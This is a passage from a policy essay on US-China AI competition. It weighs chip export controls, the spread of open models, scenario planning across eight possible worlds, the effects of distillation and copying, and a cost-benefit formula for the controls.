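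The House chairs describe the spread of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin attributes it to competition between companies. He says Alibaba released its models to attract cloud customers, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. The companies' motives matter less if Beijing later uses that dependence, and Graylin accepts that the state can direct the companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

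Chinese models are heavily used, but American companies still earn far more from AI. A cheap model may handle millions of simple requests while a better one does the difficult work, so heavy use does not mean that Chinese companies are winning the most valuable business. The spread of Chinese models is a bigger setback for Sacks, who wants the world to use American technology, than for someone who cares only about reaching AGI first.

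Open models could also help China's factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that these models reduce the compute needed to use AI across Chinese manufacturing, and that using AI there produces industrial data other countries don't have. China could use that data to improve its robots and production lines even if American controls kept it from training the most powerful models.

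## Which policies survive if one of the claims is false?

Investing in adoption and resilience at home makes sense whichever of the four claims is false. Of the main policies, denying China chips depends most on the claims being true. It fails if the chip claim is false, and if any of the other three is false, its benefits may no longer outweigh the harm it does to trade and cooperation. Spreading American technology abroad matters more if AGI is far off or easy to copy. A joint slowdown with China is most valuable if very powerful AI is near and neither country can keep it to itself.

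### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, offered Washington a way to plan without knowing how AI will develop. Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, used to build AI systems for the US government. Their *Foreign Affairs* article asks three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence and improve itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", with progress stalling for a time and systems that excel at coding still weak at judgement?
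- Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, through theft, leaks or distillation, or does it depend on hardware, data and expertise that take years to build?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI and cheaply reproducing what others invent?

Two answers to each question produce eight worlds.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
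| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down if safety falls behind |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, but build defences just as fast |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or to strengthen defences |
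| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term, and slow China with export controls |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to improve medicine, education and industry |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps as open models |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

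Sullivan and Feldman give explicit advice on export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing. This gap matters because China's government has not so far made AGI its main goal. They warn, however, that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

They don't say which world they think is most likely. They want officials to choose a base case, test each policy against it, and then protect the country against the most dangerous worlds, preferably with policies they can reverse. This method makes people state their assumptions but doesn't help them choose which ones to make. Within a month, a Brookings commentary had used the same questions to defend the H200 sales that Sullivan had called "nuts".

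Sullivan has moved a long way since 2022, when he called for as large a lead as possible. He is now openly uncertain about the timing claim and the winner claim, but as sure as ever of the chip claim. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive", because the contest has no end date. He wants the United States to make and use technology as well as invent it, and to cooperate with China on the worst risks. But he still says relaxing the chip controls means "voluntarily surrendering" one of America's most decisive advantages.

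### Removing one claim at a time

| If this claim is false | Denying chips | Spreading US technology | Slowing down with China | Adoption and resilience at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Worthwhile only if it does little harm to other aims | Useful as trade | Easier to justify | Useful |
| Timing | Weaker, and may backfire | A main aim | Less urgent | A main aim |
| Winner | Limits how much AI China can run | More important | More attractive | Urgent |
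| Chip | Fails | More important, but harder | Harder to enforce | A main source of advantage |

Sullivan and Feldman's questions can't fully test the China claim, because they count an advantage over China as part of success. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby questions the claim in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Chris McGuire, who helped develop the chip controls. Mallaby argues that in 2022 Washington had to choose between the danger of China getting powerful AI and the danger of terrorists or rogue states getting it. He says Washington lost a possible partner against the second danger by denying China chips. He would like a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and China would supply AI to countries that agreed not to release dangerous open-weight models.

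McGuire answers that joint management of AI by the two countries would be much riskier than a large American lead. He says Chinese officials think the United States used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, so they would not have cooperated in good faith. Nobody can show that Mallaby's bargain was ever available. Still, while the chip controls were in force, the two governments agreed in 2026 to talk about AI incidents, which suggests the controls don't rule out limited cooperation. Neither has agreed to restrict open-weight models, the part of the bargain Mallaby cares about most.

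Without the timing claim, chip denial is harder to defend but doesn't necessarily fail. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued in February 2026 that AI progress had plateaued, so strict controls would only hand the top of the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers. Advances in the following months made that premise outdated. The conclusion also needs a second premise, that catching up is easy, which the commentary supplies by citing analysts who regard the leading models as commodities. If AI stays bounded but is hard to copy, as in World Five, Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls.

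A long wait for AGI would also give China time to build its own advanced chip industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* warns that China would then depend less on Taiwan's factories while America still relied on them, so Chinese leaders might decide that a war over Taiwan would hurt the United States more than China.

If AI improves gradually, using it widely becomes the better investment. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* considers a future in which AI adds 1% to 5% a year to economic growth by 2030. The technology would spread everywhere long before faster growth gave one country a decisive advantage, so adoption would matter far more than who made the chips.

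Even someone who cares only about market share has a reason to limit chip sales to China, because those sales could hinder the spread of American technology. Anthropic describes a future in which American chips meet much of China's demand, leaving Huawei free to export its older chips to poorer countries.

If the chip claim is false, perhaps because China has built good alternatives to American chips and software, Sullivan and Feldman say that chip controls would be "essentially useless". But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* pairs the controls with a plan for the United States and its partners to build more compute of their own, which would still work. Slowing down jointly would become harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries controlling the chip supply could withhold the best chips from "compute havens", where developers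 go to escape the rules. If China could supply those havens, the threat would work only with China's help.

Adoption and resilience policies survive whichever claim is false, because their benefits don't depend on reaching anything before China. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says the US military can take more than a year to certify a company and its model. A faster process would help in all eight worlds, and so would the article's proposal to support displaced workers as the GI Bill supported veterans after the Second World War. But adoption and resilience can conflict, because every hospital or power company that relies on AI gives attackers another target.

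### If AGI is near but easy to copy

The winner claim could be false even if AGI is near. If an American company builds AGI, a rival such as a Chinese laboratory might copy it within months. Worlds Three and Four describe this possibility.

CNAS (2026) notes that Chinese developers try to make up for their shortage of compute partly through espionage and distillation. Chip controls directly affect neither. Suppose an American model takes 100 units of compute to train from scratch but only 20 to reproduce by copying. Suppose also that stricter controls cut a Chinese laboratory's supply from ten units a month to six.

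| Method | Compute needed | Time at 10 units a month | Time at 6 units a month | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100 units | 10 months | 16.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Copying | 20 units | 2 months | 3.3 months | 1.3 months |

The same controls delay an independent developer by more than half a year but a copier by only about six weeks. A laboratory that stole the finished model would lose only the time it needed to get the model running. China could also shorten the delay by giving one laboratory other companies' chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them.

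A fivefold saving is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds patchy evidence that distillation can make training several times cheaper. It also notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system, within seven months of its release. But distilled models lose ability as they get smaller, and some do better on tests than on other work. Epoch AI concludes that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. AGI may therefore be harder to copy than this example assumes, in which case the controls would provide more time.

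Chips matter again once the laboratory has its model, because every copy needs chips to run. Suppose the United States has seven million chips to run copies and China has one million, and each chip can run ten AI workers. The United States then has 70 million AI workers and China has 10 million. If stricter controls increased the American advantage from seven times to 12 times, China would have about 5.8 million, even if it stole the model.

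RAND similarly describes AI systems as "virtual employees" to argue that America's larger supply of compute matters more than temporary parity between models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals American models and methods but never fully closes the gap, because it lacks compute.

The number of AI workers matters more for some tasks than for others. China would need millions to transform its economy, but a few thousand might be enough to find weaknesses in a foreign power grid. China would have plenty for that under either policy.

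The limit on the number of AI workers China can run also weakens as methods improve. If the chips needed for each AI worker halved every year, China would be back to 10 million workers in about nine months without new chips. The United States would gain by the same proportion, so it would keep its 12-fold advantage. Controls are therefore better at preserving a relative advantage than at keeping China below a fixed level.

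Better methods have a similar effect on training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets developers with less compute reach an existing ability, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more from the compute they have. The biggest investors usually discover a new ability first, which gives them some time to prepare for dangerous abilities before they spread.

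Washington should use that time for defence. Sullivan and Feldman recommend that it "race defensively" in World Three, by continuing to develop the best AI while strengthening computer security, biosecurity and infrastructure against the threats each advance creates. Chip controls can't replace those defences because they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out.

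The other two policies become more attractive in this case. A country gives up less by slowing down if its lead would last only a few months, and both governments have reason to keep AGI away from terrorists. Sullivan and Feldman still expect an agreement to be hard to enforce, though. American companies would have to compete abroad on price and service, since customers could soon get similar AI elsewhere. Investors might stop paying for expensive research that rivals could copy, and the government might then have to fund more of it.

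### A bet or an insurance policy?

Farrell objects that Washington used up its leverage over China on a bet. In a January 2025 post in Programmable Mutter, he divided Biden's plan for worldwide chip controls into five bets: that more compute would keep producing better AI, that AGI was close, that export controls would work, that officials had the staff and information to run them, and that politicians would support them. If each bet had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Real chances aren't independent, and partial success is possible, but a plan can be fragile even when each part looks likely to work. Farrell thought officials had expected export controls to work like financial sanctions, but chips have no equivalent of the central clearing systems that record where money goes.

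In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 cover story for *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Newman explain why this leverage is now harder to use. For over two decades the United States was largely alone in exploiting chokepoints in finance, information and technology, but other countries now have their own. According to an excerpt in Programmable Mutter, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June 2025 that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths, and Washington withdrew some of its threats to get a deal.

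Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, so the United States and China both meet that condition. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, also in *Foreign Affairs*, warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

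Sullivan now accepts part of this argument. He wants to reduce the number of "high cards in an opponent's hand" by finding other suppliers of critical goods. But his aim is to keep the chip controls, whereas Farrell and Newman doubt that the United States can rely on its old advantages.

McGuire defends the controls as closer to insurance. He recalls that some Biden officials were certain that more compute would keep improving AI, while he thought it only a strong possibility. They all expected the controls to bring a positive return "no matter what". Mallaby had heard a riskier argument from the head of a major laboratory, who said that slowing China for three or four years was enough because the contest would then be over. McGuire says the officials never tied the policy to an intelligence explosion.

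People buy fire insurance even though their houses probably won't burn down, as long as the premium is low enough. McGuire's claim is stronger than that, because he thinks the controls pay off even without a fire. The earlier test compared the chance of AGI with the ratio of cost to benefit. Adding three more terms shows where he and Farrell disagree. The controls are worth having if:

**pqB + M > C + L**

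- *p* is the probability that AGI arrives while the controls still hold China back.
- *q* is the probability that the controls then make a decisive difference.
- *B* is the benefit if they do.
- *M* is the benefit that doesn't depend on AGI, such as slower Chinese weapons development.
- *C* is the direct cost, including lost sales and enforcement.
- *L* is the value of the leverage and cooperation that the United States gives up.

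If *M* is greater than *C* + *L*, the controls are worthwhile even if AGI never comes, which is McGuire's position. Otherwise they are worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (*C* + *L* − *M*) / *qB*. The table shows the necessary chance of AGI for illustrative values of *B* = 100, *C* = 2 and *M* = 1.

| | Little lost leverage (*L* = 1) | Much lost leverage (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is hard to copy (*q* = 20%)** | 10% | 30% |
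| **AGI is easy to copy (*q* = 5%)** | 40% | Never worthwhile |

If the chance of AGI is 20%, the controls are worthwhile only if AGI is hard to copy and the United States gives up little leverage by imposing them.

Companies can report lost sales, and officials can roughly estimate the military benefits. Forecasters can estimate *p*, and we will eventually learn how accurate they were. Nobody can measure *q*, *B* or *L*. There has never been a contest over AGI from which to estimate *q*, and *B* includes the value of avoiding domination by an authoritarian state, which has no market price. *L* depends partly on agreements Beijing might have made under a different policy.

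People even disagree about whether *L* is a cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that maintaining export controls preserves the option of using the chip supply for other purposes. On that view, the controls save leverage for later, so *L* could be negative. A negative *L* is less likely if China learns to make good chips in the meantime, because the leverage would then disappear.

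Washington can affect *L* even though it can't measure it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that switching between strict and loose controls has produced "the worst of both worlds", because companies in the supply chain can't plan for either. Stable rules and alternative supplies of rare earths would lower the premium, so a smaller chance of AGI would justify the controls.
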